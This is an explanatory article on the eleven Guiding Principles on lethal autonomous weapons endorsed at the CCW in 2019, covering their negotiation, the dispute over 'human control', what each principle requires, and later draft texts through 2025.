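# The 11 Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons (2019)

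## How did states come to agree on eleven principles?

The 11 Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems are non-binding statements about weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, endorsed the principles in Geneva in November 2019. By then, governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW for more than five years, but they had not agreed on how to define them or whether existing law could deal with them.

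### The convention and its rule of consensus

The CCW opened for signature in 1981, and 128 states were party to it in 2026. It is a framework treaty, so the convention itself contains general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols that states accept separately. One protocol bans blinding laser weapons. Amended Protocol II covers mines and booby-traps, and Protocol V covers explosive remnants of war, according to UN Geneva's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' Amended Protocol II Group of Experts Meets* (2019). States can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them. The US Congressional Research Service noted in its *Report to Congress on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) that the CCW had previously been a forum for discussing new weapon technologies.

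The treaty belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three rules of IHL come up constantly in the debate on autonomous weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack requires an attacker to take feasible steps to check a target and spare civilians. No state at the CCW denied that these rules apply to autonomous weapons, but states disagreed over whether the rules are clear enough when a machine picks the target.

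A new protocol would bind every state that ratified it. States can also agree on texts that create no legal obligation, such as declarations, codes of conduct or guiding principles. Lawyers call these texts soft law. A government that ignores a soft-law commitment breaks no treaty, though it may face political consequences.

The CCW takes all its decisions by consensus, so a proposal fails if even one state party objects. Human Rights Watch (2020) complained that this lets a single country block an agreement sought by a majority. The rule also affects drafting, because a text has to be worded so that even the most reluctant government will not object. Governments are less likely to object to soft law than to a treaty.

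### How the subject reached the CCW

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched its drive for a ban in April 2013 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). The UN Human Rights Council took up the issue the same year, on the basis of a report by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. *Human control for human rights* (Acheson, 2018) traces the UN's involvement to that report. Ray Acheson covers the Geneva talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

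States moved the discussion to the CCW in 2014 and held three years of informal meetings there. In December 2016 the treaty's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the Group is open to every state party, and other states, international organisations and campaigners can attend. Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" for the technology. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Moa Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that states kept this mandate broad on purpose because, after three years of talks, they still held very different views of what the problem was. Money was also short, and according to a United Nations (2017) meeting record, states had made the Group's first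 meetings conditional on funds being in place by 1 March 2017.

Campaigners had mixed feelings about the more formal setting. Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, complained in *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots* (2019) that the talks had become more technical and focused less on ethics and human rights.

### The ten "possible" principles of 2018

The Group met for ten days in 2018 under Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador. According to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, eighty-eight states took part in the August session and approved its report at 1.15 in the morning after gruelling negotiations.

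That report, the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), listed ten "Possible Guiding Principles". These were points on which delegations had converged, including that IHL applies in full, that humans stay responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, that states must check new weapons for legality, and, in the last principle, that the CCW is an appropriate place for the subject. The Group qualified the list by calling the principles "possible" and by affirming them without prejudice to the result of future discussions.

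Austria, Brazil and Chile had asked for much more in a working paper that proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Busby and Cuthbertson (2018), in *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*, reported that a majority wanted treaty negotiations but that the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked them. Once negotiations were ruled out, the Group could still record the ten principles. Even Wareham, who thought principles wholly insufficient, found the list an encouraging sign that the forum could agree on something.

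The Group recommended another ten days of meetings for 2019, but the states parties granted seven. Acheson (2019), in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, attributes the cut to Russia alone.

### The 2019 sessions

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a diplomat from North Macedonia, chaired the Group in 2019. It met formally from 25 to 29 March and on 20 and 21 August. The first morning began with a dispute over procedure. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), there was a strong push to strike the chair's clarifying questions from the programme of work. Because the formal schedule was shorter than before, Gjorgjinski added informal consultations, which brought the total back to ten days by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's count. France objected that these sessions had no interpretation, so delegations could not take part on equal terms.

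Gjorgjinski used the ten existing principles as a framework for new conclusions, a method he described in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). His draft for the May consultation placed each new conclusion under one of the principles. His June draft presented some of the conclusions as possible new principles, so the length of the list was not yet settled. More than 50 states met to discuss that draft on 28 June, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told them there that more guiding principles would not be enough.

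States agreed on only one new principle, (c), on human-machine interaction, meaning the part people play in designing, deploying and using a weapon. The campaign organisation Article 36 (2019) pointed out that this was the only addition to the 2018 list. The rest of the list stayed the same, except that the old principles (c) to (j) moved down a letter. The Group also recommended dropping the word "possible" but kept the clause about not prejudging future discussions, so states gave the list a firmer status in 2019 without giving up any of their positions on what should follow it.

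### What states wanted in 2019

Those positions were far apart. The largest camp wanted a treaty. By late October 2019, 30 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, including Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan (Wareham and Kantack, 2020, *Report on Activities*). Jordan had joined the list during the August session and Namibia in October. China was also on the list, but it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development or production. Other states favoured a binding instrument that would regulate the weapons or impose duties on their users without necessarily banning them. Some wanted a sixth CCW protocol, others a separate treaty, and a few asked for a moratorium in the meantime.

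France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which would have no legal force but might later grow into a code of conduct. They wanted to base it on the guiding principles and argued that it was high time to use the Group's findings. Ireland, Italy and Switzerland supported a declaration in November. For France, the declaration was an alternative to a treaty, since Wareham and Kantack list France among the states that opposed new international law.

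Portugal offered the year's only new idea, suggesting that the Group compile the existing law that applies to autonomous weapons and good practices for following it. The model was the Montreux Document of 2008, which did the same for private military and security companies in armed conflict. The compilation would create no new obligations, and some delegations thought it was similar to the code of conduct already under discussion.

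Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States argued that no further legal measures were needed because international humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Russia and the United States added that autonomy might improve respect for the law, for example by making attacks more precise. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan disagreed, and Brazil feared that the weapons would weaken the idea of accountability.

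Argentina's proposal did not fit any one of these camps. Argentina wanted states to improve their weapons reviews and exchange more information about those reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires these legal checks of new weapons. Austria replied that each state conducts its reviews at its own discretion, so they do nothing to build an international standard.

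States with all these positions could accept the principles because the principles committed nobody to any of them. Governments that wanted a treaty could treat them as a first step. France and Germany could draw on them for their own proposal. The United States and Russia could read the first principle, that IHL continues to apply fully, as support for their view that existing law was sufficient.

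### The dispute over "human control"

The hardest dispute of August 2019 was over the phrase "human control". Most states had used it when discussing weapons and the use of force since the debate began in 2014. Gill's summary of the 2018 talks, annexed to that year's United Nations report, described human control as a concept that delegations generally saw as central to further work.

The United States and Australia disliked the term and argued that people could understand "control" in different, even contradictory, ways. The United States preferred "human judgement". Its Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Australia described its own "system of control", in which people direct the military's processes at every stage, from design and training to use.

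The disagreement over terms was substantive. A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon, by deciding that it suits the target and the surroundings. "Control" suggests that someone can still direct the weapon after launch. According to the United Nations chair's summary, several delegations said human control depended on being able to intervene once the weapon was active. Others answered that many weapons already in service allow no real-time supervision, and that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. A government with such weapons had reason to worry about what a requirement of "human control" might later be read to forbid. Wareham wanted the term for much the same reason, because it covers both judgement and actions.

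Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom sought a compromise by suggesting substitutes for "human control", such as human responsibility, supervision, involvement or authority. When the August session opened, however, the draft recommendations contained a new reference to human control, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019). More than a dozen states stressed the importance of the concept that day. According to Acheson, Russia spent the same day trying to delete the reference, along with the references to ethics.

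The last meeting ran until 03:08 on 22 August, and the final report left out "human control" as a standalone phrase. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the removal to the insistence of the US delegation and record criticism from several other delegations, notably Brazil and Costa Rica. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, reports that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom all opposed the term, including in the new principle, while Austria, Chile, Ecuador and South Africa joined Brazil and Costa Rica in trying to restore it. Acheson campaigns against these weapons and is not neutral, but the two accounts are compatible, since several governments could dislike the phrase and one firm refusal was enough under the consensus rule. France's opposition was odd because its armed forces minister had said earlier that year that the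 country would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine beyond human control.

States settled on "human-machine interaction". The phrase came out of Gill's work in 2018, when the Group listed the points in a weapon's life at which people and machines interact, from political direction before development, through testing and deployment, to assessment after use. Because the phrase names a subject without setting a standard, a state can affirm that interaction between people and weapons should secure compliance with the law without accepting any minimum of control. This made principle (c) acceptable to the United States. The final report still uses the word "control" in one subordinate place, where it mentions "elements of control and judgement" as something to discuss further. In the small hours, the US delegation said it was willing to talk about human control in future, and Austria,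 Germany, Brazil and Chile answered that they expected the Group to do so the following year.

### Russia's resistance and the decision of November

Russia's objections were about the Group's next steps and how much time it would have for them. Its delegation skipped the informal consultations, then arrived in August with changes to every paragraph of the draft conclusions and recommendations. The chair put these on a screen for delegates to work through. In a late-night session, Russia also insisted that autonomy is not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, arguing that many existing weapons have some autonomy.

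The draft mandate for 2020 and 2021 spoke of the "clarification and development of normative and operational frameworks". The wording was deliberately vague, so that supporters of a treaty could take a normative framework to mean a treaty and others could take it to mean guidelines. The United States objected because it suspected that the wording was meant to lead to a treaty, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected because the wording did not mention one. Russia objected to the word "development", arguing that the Group had no right to change its own mandate and that only the next Review Conference, in 2021, could do so. The Group could not resolve this point and referred it to the annual meeting of states parties, along with the question of how many days the Group should meet.

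Almost every state wanted 30 days of meetings over the two years. Russia alone held out for 20, citing the CCW's finances. The CCW was short of money, and the same annual meeting adopted measures to recover unpaid contributions and created a voluntary fund to keep the treaty's support staff working. The other governments knew about the shortage and still wanted 30 days.

Ninety-one countries attended the meeting from 13 to 15 November 2019. Delegates negotiated the final report behind closed doors, in small rooms without interpretation, which Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, called unprecedented. The outcome looks like a trade. Russia gave way on "development", and the Group was to recommend how to clarify, consider and develop parts of a "normative and operational framework". Russia did better on meeting time. The Group would meet for ten days in 2020 and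 between ten and twenty in 2021, which guaranteed the 20 days Russia had asked for and capped the total at the 30 that nearly everyone else wanted.

The states parties endorsed the principles and attached them as an annex to the meeting's report, the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), which records the decision in one sentence. The states also allowed the Group to develop the principles further. Any resulting recommendation would again need consensus, and the meetings would take place only if the convention's finances permitted.

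## What do the principles say, and how far do they bind anyone?

The text endorsed by states opens with a short paragraph on the status of the eleven principles. In it, the Group affirmed that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its continued work, noted that autonomous weapons may pose challenges to IHL, and affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

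States wrote the principles mainly for the Group's own use. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes points out that the opening paragraph presents them as guidance for further work, not as the product of that work. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, similarly describes their purpose as "to guide the work of the Group". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) also insisted that they were never meant to be an end in themselves.

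The endorsement created no legal obligation, so a state is obliged to follow a principle only where other law already requires it to. The wording largely reflects this. Three principles, (b), (d) and (e), use "must", and all three rest on law that existed before 2019. Most of the others use "should".

| Principle | Subject | Key words | Law that already bound states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL and autonomous weapons | "continues to apply fully" | IHL treaties and custom |
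| (b) | Human responsibility | "must be retained" | Rules on state and individual responsibility |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction | "should ensure" | The duty to comply with IHL, but no rule on interaction itself |
| (d) | Accountability and command | "must be ensured" | Rules on state and individual responsibility |
| (e) | Legal review of new weapons | "determination must be made" | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, for parties to it |
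| (f) | Security and proliferation | "should be considered" | No general rule, though the Arms Trade Treaty covers transfers by its parties |
| (g) | Risk assessment | "should be part of" | No general rule |
| (h) | Benefits for compliance | "consideration should be given" | None |
| (i) | Treating machines as people | "should not be anthropomorphized" | None |
| (j) | Peaceful technology | "should not hamper" | None |
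| (k) | The CCW as a forum | "offers an appropriate framework" | None |

### Existing law and weapons reviews: (a) and (e)

Under principle (a), IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including any lethal autonomous ones that states may develop and use. Treaties and customary law had already established this. Moyes thinks the principle adds nothing, because no state at the CCW had argued the opposite. He calls that opposing view a straw man that delegations were comfortable rejecting.

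His more serious complaint is that principle (a) leaves out international human rights law. IHL applies only in armed conflict, so human rights law would govern a police force's use of an autonomous weapon outside a war, yet none of the eleven principles mentions it by name. Principles (c) and (d) do refer to "applicable international law", which could include it. But (d) covers weapons "in the framework of the CCW", and Moyes argues that this wording points the reader back to armed conflict. The omission reflects a division among delegations. According to the chair's summary in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), they held a range of views on whether human rights law was relevant to the Group's work.

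Governments can also agree on principle (a) while disagreeing about what IHL demands. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the Group, describes existing IHL as "a comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL worldwide, disagrees. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that existing law imposes strict limits but does not answer every question, and that states differ over which limits follow from it.

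Principle (e) is about weapons reviews. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This wording closely follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, so parties to the protocol already had the duty. The United States is not a party. Its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind non-parties too, and describes the country's own reviews as good practice. Principle (e) begins "In accordance with States' obligations under international law", so a state without the duty does not acquire it by endorsing the principle.

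The principle also gives no guidance on how to review a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict. The ICRC argues that a reviewer must be able to anticipate how the weapon will operate, and that a state needs to review it again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record that in 2019 the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, warned that functions based on machine learning are difficult to review. A year later the United States proposed practical steps, such as consulting lawyers early in development and reviewing modified weapons or new uses of old ones. These would add detail to principle (e), but they too were proposals for good practice.

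### Responsibility, accountability and interaction: (b), (c) and (d)

Under principle (b), people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. The requirement to retain human responsibility has a firm basis in existing law, which makes a state responsible for the acts of its armed forces and individuals responsible for their own violations of IHL. The US commentary applies these rules to designers, developers, procurement officials, commanders and operators, each of whom is responsible for his or her own decisions that IHL governs, even when a machine is used.

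The same commentary contains two qualifications that make (b) less reassuring. Under IHL, a decision is judged on the information available at the time, and unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians after careful design, honest testing and a reasonable decision to launch, it is possible that nobody has broken the law. This can happen with an ordinary missile too, but the problem grows if more of the outcome depends on how the machine behaves after launch. Delegations disagreed in 2019 about whether autonomy would create such an "accountability gap". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) found it undisputed that humans must retain responsibility, but found that little of the policy debate had dealt with how they would be held responsible in practice.

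Moyes sees some use in principle (b), noting that even opponents of autonomous weapons slip into treating machines as if they had legal duties. They argue, for example, that a weapon could not apply the rule of proportionality, but only people are supposed to apply that rule. He thinks the principle's sentence on the life cycle adds little, however, because it does not address how autonomy may strain the link between a commander's accountability and actual responsibility for what happens.

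This strain is also his main concern about principle (d). Under (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using emerging weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Here "control" is part of a standard military phrase that describes the organisation around the weapon. It does not require that anyone be able to direct the weapon itself. The United States reads (d) as a call for familiar practices such as a clear chain of command, military discipline, procedures for reporting and investigating incidents, and punishment where appropriate. The United States also calls for rigorous testing and training, so that commanders understand a weapon's likely effects and have standards they can be held to.

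Moyes credits (d) with answering the claim that autonomy necessarily produces an accountability gap, because any gap would come from the way people have organised the weapon's use. But he warns that, even with a chain of command, a military might authorise a weapon to operate with too much freedom and then formally hold a commander accountable for results that he or she could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented. Over time, expectations could shift until responsibility is spread so widely that it falls on no one. Moyes thinks British and Australian working papers are heading this way, because they treat the issue as part of a broad system of bureaucratic procedures. This is a prediction, and he offers no case in which it has happened. Still, neither (b) nor (d) contains a test for whether a commander's responsibility is real or only formal.

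Such a test would have to concern the relation between the commander and the weapon, which principle (c) covers. States chose the phrase "human-machine interaction" after the United States refused "human control". Under (c), this interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that the weapon's potential use complies with applicable international law, particularly IHL. States should consider a range of factors when deciding on its "quality and extent", including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the whole weapons system.

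Compliance with the law was already compulsory. The new idea, that interaction between people and weapons is a means of securing compliance, is advisory. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the addition. Moyes also calls it useful, because it links interaction to legal compliance and implies that different weapons and settings may need different arrangements, but regards it "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

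Moyes observes that the phrase "operational context" could mean the circumstances of one particular operation, or something as broad as use at sea. The narrow reading requires somebody to look at the actual place and time of an attack, whereas the broad one would let engineers and officials settle the matter years earlier, when they design the weapon and write its manual.

States left the question open because they could not agree on the type and degree of control needed at each stage. Several delegations thought limits on a weapon's duration and range of operation were relevant. Another view was that human judgement must come reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted moral considerations to count alongside legal and military ones, and held that ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force. None of this is in principle (c). The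 US described good interaction as thorough testing, trained operators and an interface that gives clear feedback and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. That would be a reasonable reading of (c), and an armed force could do most of it before any particular attack.

### Safeguards and risk assessment: (f) and (g)

Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups. "Consider" is a weak verb, since a state that considers a risk and then accepts it has complied. The principle changed little for the United States, because a Defense Department directive already required anti-tamper mechanisms and similar protections. Moyes remarks that the paragraph could apply to any weapon. He also objects to the mention of terrorist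 groups, arguing that any party to a conflict can commit crimes of terror and that the CCW did not need the label.

Moyes is more hopeful about (g), which he thinks is perhaps the only principle that creates room for productive work, though on weapons in general rather than autonomy specifically. Under (g), states should assess the risks of emerging technologies "in any weapons systems" and take steps to reduce them, from the first designs through testing to deployment. He is interested in how loose this wording is. Unlike (e), (g) does not depend on a treaty that some states have not joined, so every state at the CCW accepted it on the same terms. An assessment could cover sources of unpredictability inside a weapon and the cumulative harm from a whole type of weapon, which IHL tends to miss because it examines one attack at a time.

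The United States also values risk assessments because they let a state weigh a technology's benefits against its risks and make adjustments as research continues. Some delegations warned in 2019 that such weighing could become a slippery slope. Principle (g) is compatible with either view. It sets no level of risk at which a state should abandon a weapon, and it includes no provision for publishing assessments.

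### Claimed benefits: (h)

Under principle (h), states should give consideration to using these technologies "in upholding compliance with IHL" and other legal obligations. The United States was the main force behind it. Its case appears in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper that lists five ways to reduce the risk to civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves, as some anti-aircraft shells do so that they cause no damage when they fall to earth.
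- Artificial intelligence can search surveillance video and make commanders more aware of civilians nearby.
- Better software can predict the effects of an attack more accurately.
- Automated targeting can make weapons more precise, so that fewer or smaller warheads are enough.
- Robots can scout ahead of a patrol, which reduces the need for soldiers to return fire at once in self-defence.

The paper uses the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam to illustrate precision. American aircraft bombed it in hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

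Moyes accepts that a new weapon may carry less risk for civilians than an older one, but he objects to the framing of principle (h). The principle does not compare the technology with an older weapon or identify a problem it would solve, so it presents weapons as actively protecting civilians. He also argues that people can always comply with the law, if necessary by not attacking, so speaking of "upholding" compliance implies that present conduct is lawful and that future conduct will be too.

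The US commentary partly answers this by pointing out that civilians die in war even when everyone obeys the law, and that technology might save some of them. This is a good reason to want more precise weapons, but a weaker defence of the wording of (h), because reducing deaths from lawful attacks does not improve compliance. The 2019 US working paper has examples that fit the wording better, such as weapons that automatically log their own operation and so help investigators.

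The evidence for precision is also stronger than the evidence for letting a machine choose the target. At the Thanh Hoa bridge, people chose the target and the bombs only homed in on it. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes weapons that merely lock on to a predefined target and software that helps people decide. Several of the American examples are of these two kinds.

### Limits on the debate itself: (i), (j) and (k)

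The last three principles concern how states should discuss the subject. Under (i), they should not anthropomorphise the technology when making policy. Moyes and the United States largely agree on this principle. The US commentary warns that treating weapons like people leads people to misjudge what machines can do and obscures the fact that IHL imposes duties on states and individuals. The United States adds that a "smart" weapon cannot violate IHL any more than a "dumb" one can. Moyes considers (i) a useful reminder that probably adds little.

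Principle (j) is more contentious. It provides that nothing states discuss or adopt at the CCW should slow the development of "intelligent autonomous technologies" for peaceful purposes or make them harder to obtain, but it does not define the term. Moyes thinks the fear that CCW measures would hold back civilian technology is exaggerated. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers had no evident effect on civilian lasers, and he finds it implausible that states would ban sensors and computers by accident. He takes the worry about access more seriously, since governments might restrict exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. The principle mentions only peaceful uses, but the United States reads it more broadly, arguing that states should not restrict research on the grounds that the results might be used in weapons, and that "defensive or other beneficial purposes" should also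 remain unhindered.

In principle (k), states call the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the issue, one that seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Moyes highlights the word "an", which leaves states free to take the issue elsewhere. The US commentary instead supports the Group as "the appropriate multilateral forum", on the grounds that it includes the states with relevant practice, brings in technical and military experts, and adopts its reports by consensus.

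### An invented example: six hours over a radar network

A hypothetical case helps show what the principles would mean for a commander who wants to suppress an enemy's air defences. She launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until its sensors detect a target. It searches a set area for six hours, compares radar emissions with a stored library of enemy signals, and dives on the first match. At launch, she does not know which radar it will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC (2026) treats this lack of advance knowledge as typical of autonomous weapons.

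Principle (a) refers her to IHL, which imposes demanding duties. In the ICRC's view, she must satisfy herself before activation that every strike the munition might make in the area during the six hours will be lawful, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee. Distinction is easier to satisfy because a military radar is a military objective by its nature, so its status will probably not change during the flight. She still has to know whether the munition could mistake a civilian airport's radar for a military one. Proportionality is harder. If the enemy parks a mobile radar beside an apartment block in the fourth hour, the expected harm to civilians rises even though the target is the same. Treaty and customary law also require her to do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

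Principle (a) affirms that the law applies but does not settle when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. The 2019 US working paper says that mere activation "might not constitute an 'attack' at all". The answer affects when a commander must make legal assessments and how much of the operation each must cover.

The other principles add little for her. Under (b) and (d), she answers for her decision to launch, and her superiors answer for what they authorised. If her state is a party to Additional Protocol I, its lawyers should have reviewed the munition under (e) long before. Principles (f) and (g) mostly concern the people who built and bought it, though she would learn from a good risk assessment how often it confuses civilian and military signals. Principle (h) might lead planners to ask whether the munition endangers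 fewer civilians than an air raid on the same radars. Only (c) bears directly on how she uses the munition. Under it, somebody should consider the context and the weapon's capabilities. She could note that few people live in the area and that the munition did well in tests, and then launch.

The principles would apply in exactly the same way if the details of this example changed. The area could be a stretch of desert or a province with a large city in it, since the principles contain no limit on size and no rule about populated places. The flight could last six days instead of six hours, and the state could reprogram the munition to target soldiers instead of radars. Yet the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which attacks on people with such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds, and a stored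 target profile is unlikely to cover every sign of either.

The ICRC wants a treaty to settle these points. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the area, duration and number of strikes, allow only targets that are military by nature, and keep the weapons away from civilians. The Group added limits on area and duration to its own drafts only later. Under the US commentary's proposed conclusions, a commander must take feasible precautions, which may include monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms.

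For the commander, the most important omission is the ability to abort. No principle requires a radio link to the munition, or a mechanism that disables it when the six hours are over. If she learns in the fourth hour that the radar now stands beside an apartment block, IHL obliges her to do what is feasible to stop the strike, but if she cannot contact the munition, nothing may be feasible. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions might then have required her to choose a different weapon at the outset, but she would have to look for that answer in IHL because the eleven principles do not include it.

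## What did states do with the principles after 2019?

The states parties had left the Group free to develop the principles further, and in 2020 governments began to work out what each one required in practice. Several wrote national commentaries. The US commentary proposed conclusions on precautions and weapons reviews. Brazil submitted a roadmap for implementing all eleven principles. In 2021, however, the Group could not agree on substantive conclusions, so two years after the endorsement it had added nothing to the list.

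The Sixth Review Conference extended the Group's work in December 2021. In 2022 the Group had to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus, with the CCW's existing protocols as one example. It met for ten days that year under the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico. Three of those days were informal, according to the Group's report, GGE on LAWS (2022).

### The six-state paper of 2022

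Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed building on the principles without a treaty. Australia, South Korea and the United States had blocked treaty negotiations in 2018. The six governments' working paper, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), reprints all eleven principles and cites five of them as the basis for more detailed provisions: (b), (c), (e), (f) and (g).

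The six governments added the most to principle (c), on human-machine interaction. They repeated it word for word and followed it with twelve good practices, including realistic testing, readable interfaces, training, rules of engagement and the investigation of incidents. They expanded principle (g), on risk, with measures that "can include" limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, as well as self-destruct mechanisms. The ICRC wanted a treaty to impose limits of this kind, but the six-state paper lets each government choose among them. The six governments also proposed barring states from designing weapons to attack civilians, or autonomous functions to carry out attacks for which the human command would not be responsible.

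The paper would have created no legal obligation. States would "intend to" implement it "as appropriate" and share their experience voluntarily. It did not become an agreed CCW text, but several of its good practices reappeared in later drafts.

### A mandate for "elements of an instrument"

In November 2023 the states parties gave the Group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments on both sides could again accept the wording. According to a Dutch briefing, Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the Group's first three-year mandate, and states asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The Group ended up needing all three years.

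Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the Group throughout. At its second session in 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a set of draft elements that he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign monitor Automated Decision Research, counted more than 70 such states.

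### The December 2025 draft beside the principles

Four paragraphs in the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) closely follow principles from 2019. States had agreed on this version only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

| Principle of 2019 | Key words in 2019 | Draft paragraph | Key words in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
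| (a) | IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems" | II.4 | IHL "applies fully to the development and use of LAWS" |
| (b) | "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" | V.1 | "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines" |
| (d) | "Accountability for developing, deploying and using" weapons "must be ensured" | V.2 | "States must ensure individual accountability" |
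| (e) | "determination must be made" | IV.1 | States "should" conduct "legal reviews" |

Principle (a) covers the "potential" development and use of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Paragraph II.4 makes a small first change by dropping the word "potential". *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in Arab News, noted that countries were already developing and using weapons that select targets without human intervention.

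Paragraph V.1 is more precise than principle (b), which requires "human responsibility" without specifying whose. V.1 names states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, and covers all their decisions about these weapons, not only decisions on use. Both contain a nearly identical sentence on the weapon's life cycle. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but added that responsibility means little without meaningful human control.

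Paragraph V.2 keeps the "responsible chain of human command and control" from principle (d) and makes clear that states have the duty. It is otherwise narrower than the principle, since it leaves out development and deployment, covering only use, and refers only to IHL rather than to "applicable international law" as a whole.

On weapons reviews, the draft uses "should" where principle (e) used "must". However, principle (e) added no requirement for countries outside Additional Protocol I, while paragraph IV.1 of the draft recommends reviews to every state "in addition to their legal obligations". The next paragraph recommends another review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

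Some of the principles have no clear successor in the draft, which contains nothing on terrorist groups or hacking (f), the technology's possible benefits for legal compliance (h) or peaceful uses (j). It keeps the warning against anthropomorphism (i) only as the legal point that IHL imposes obligations on people and states, "not on machines". It also omits the phrase "human-machine interaction" and mentions only understandable "human-machine interfaces".

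### What the draft added

The December draft contains a characterisation of LAWS, which states lacked in 2019. It covers any integrated combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if a person sets the target's parameters, or if it can also be used without killing anyone.

The draft also contains prohibitions, which the principles lack. Most of them restate existing law, which already bars states from using any weapon, autonomous or not, that is inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL. Paragraph III.2 is more specific to autonomy, because it prohibits using a LAWS if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Another paragraph extends to manufacture, stockpiling and transfer, so states would have obligations before a weapon is used.

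In place of "human-machine interaction", the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase joins the word that the United States preferred in 2019 to the one it refused. States should secure this judgement and control through several measures:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with regard for ethical considerations.
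- Those responsible for the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting its types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

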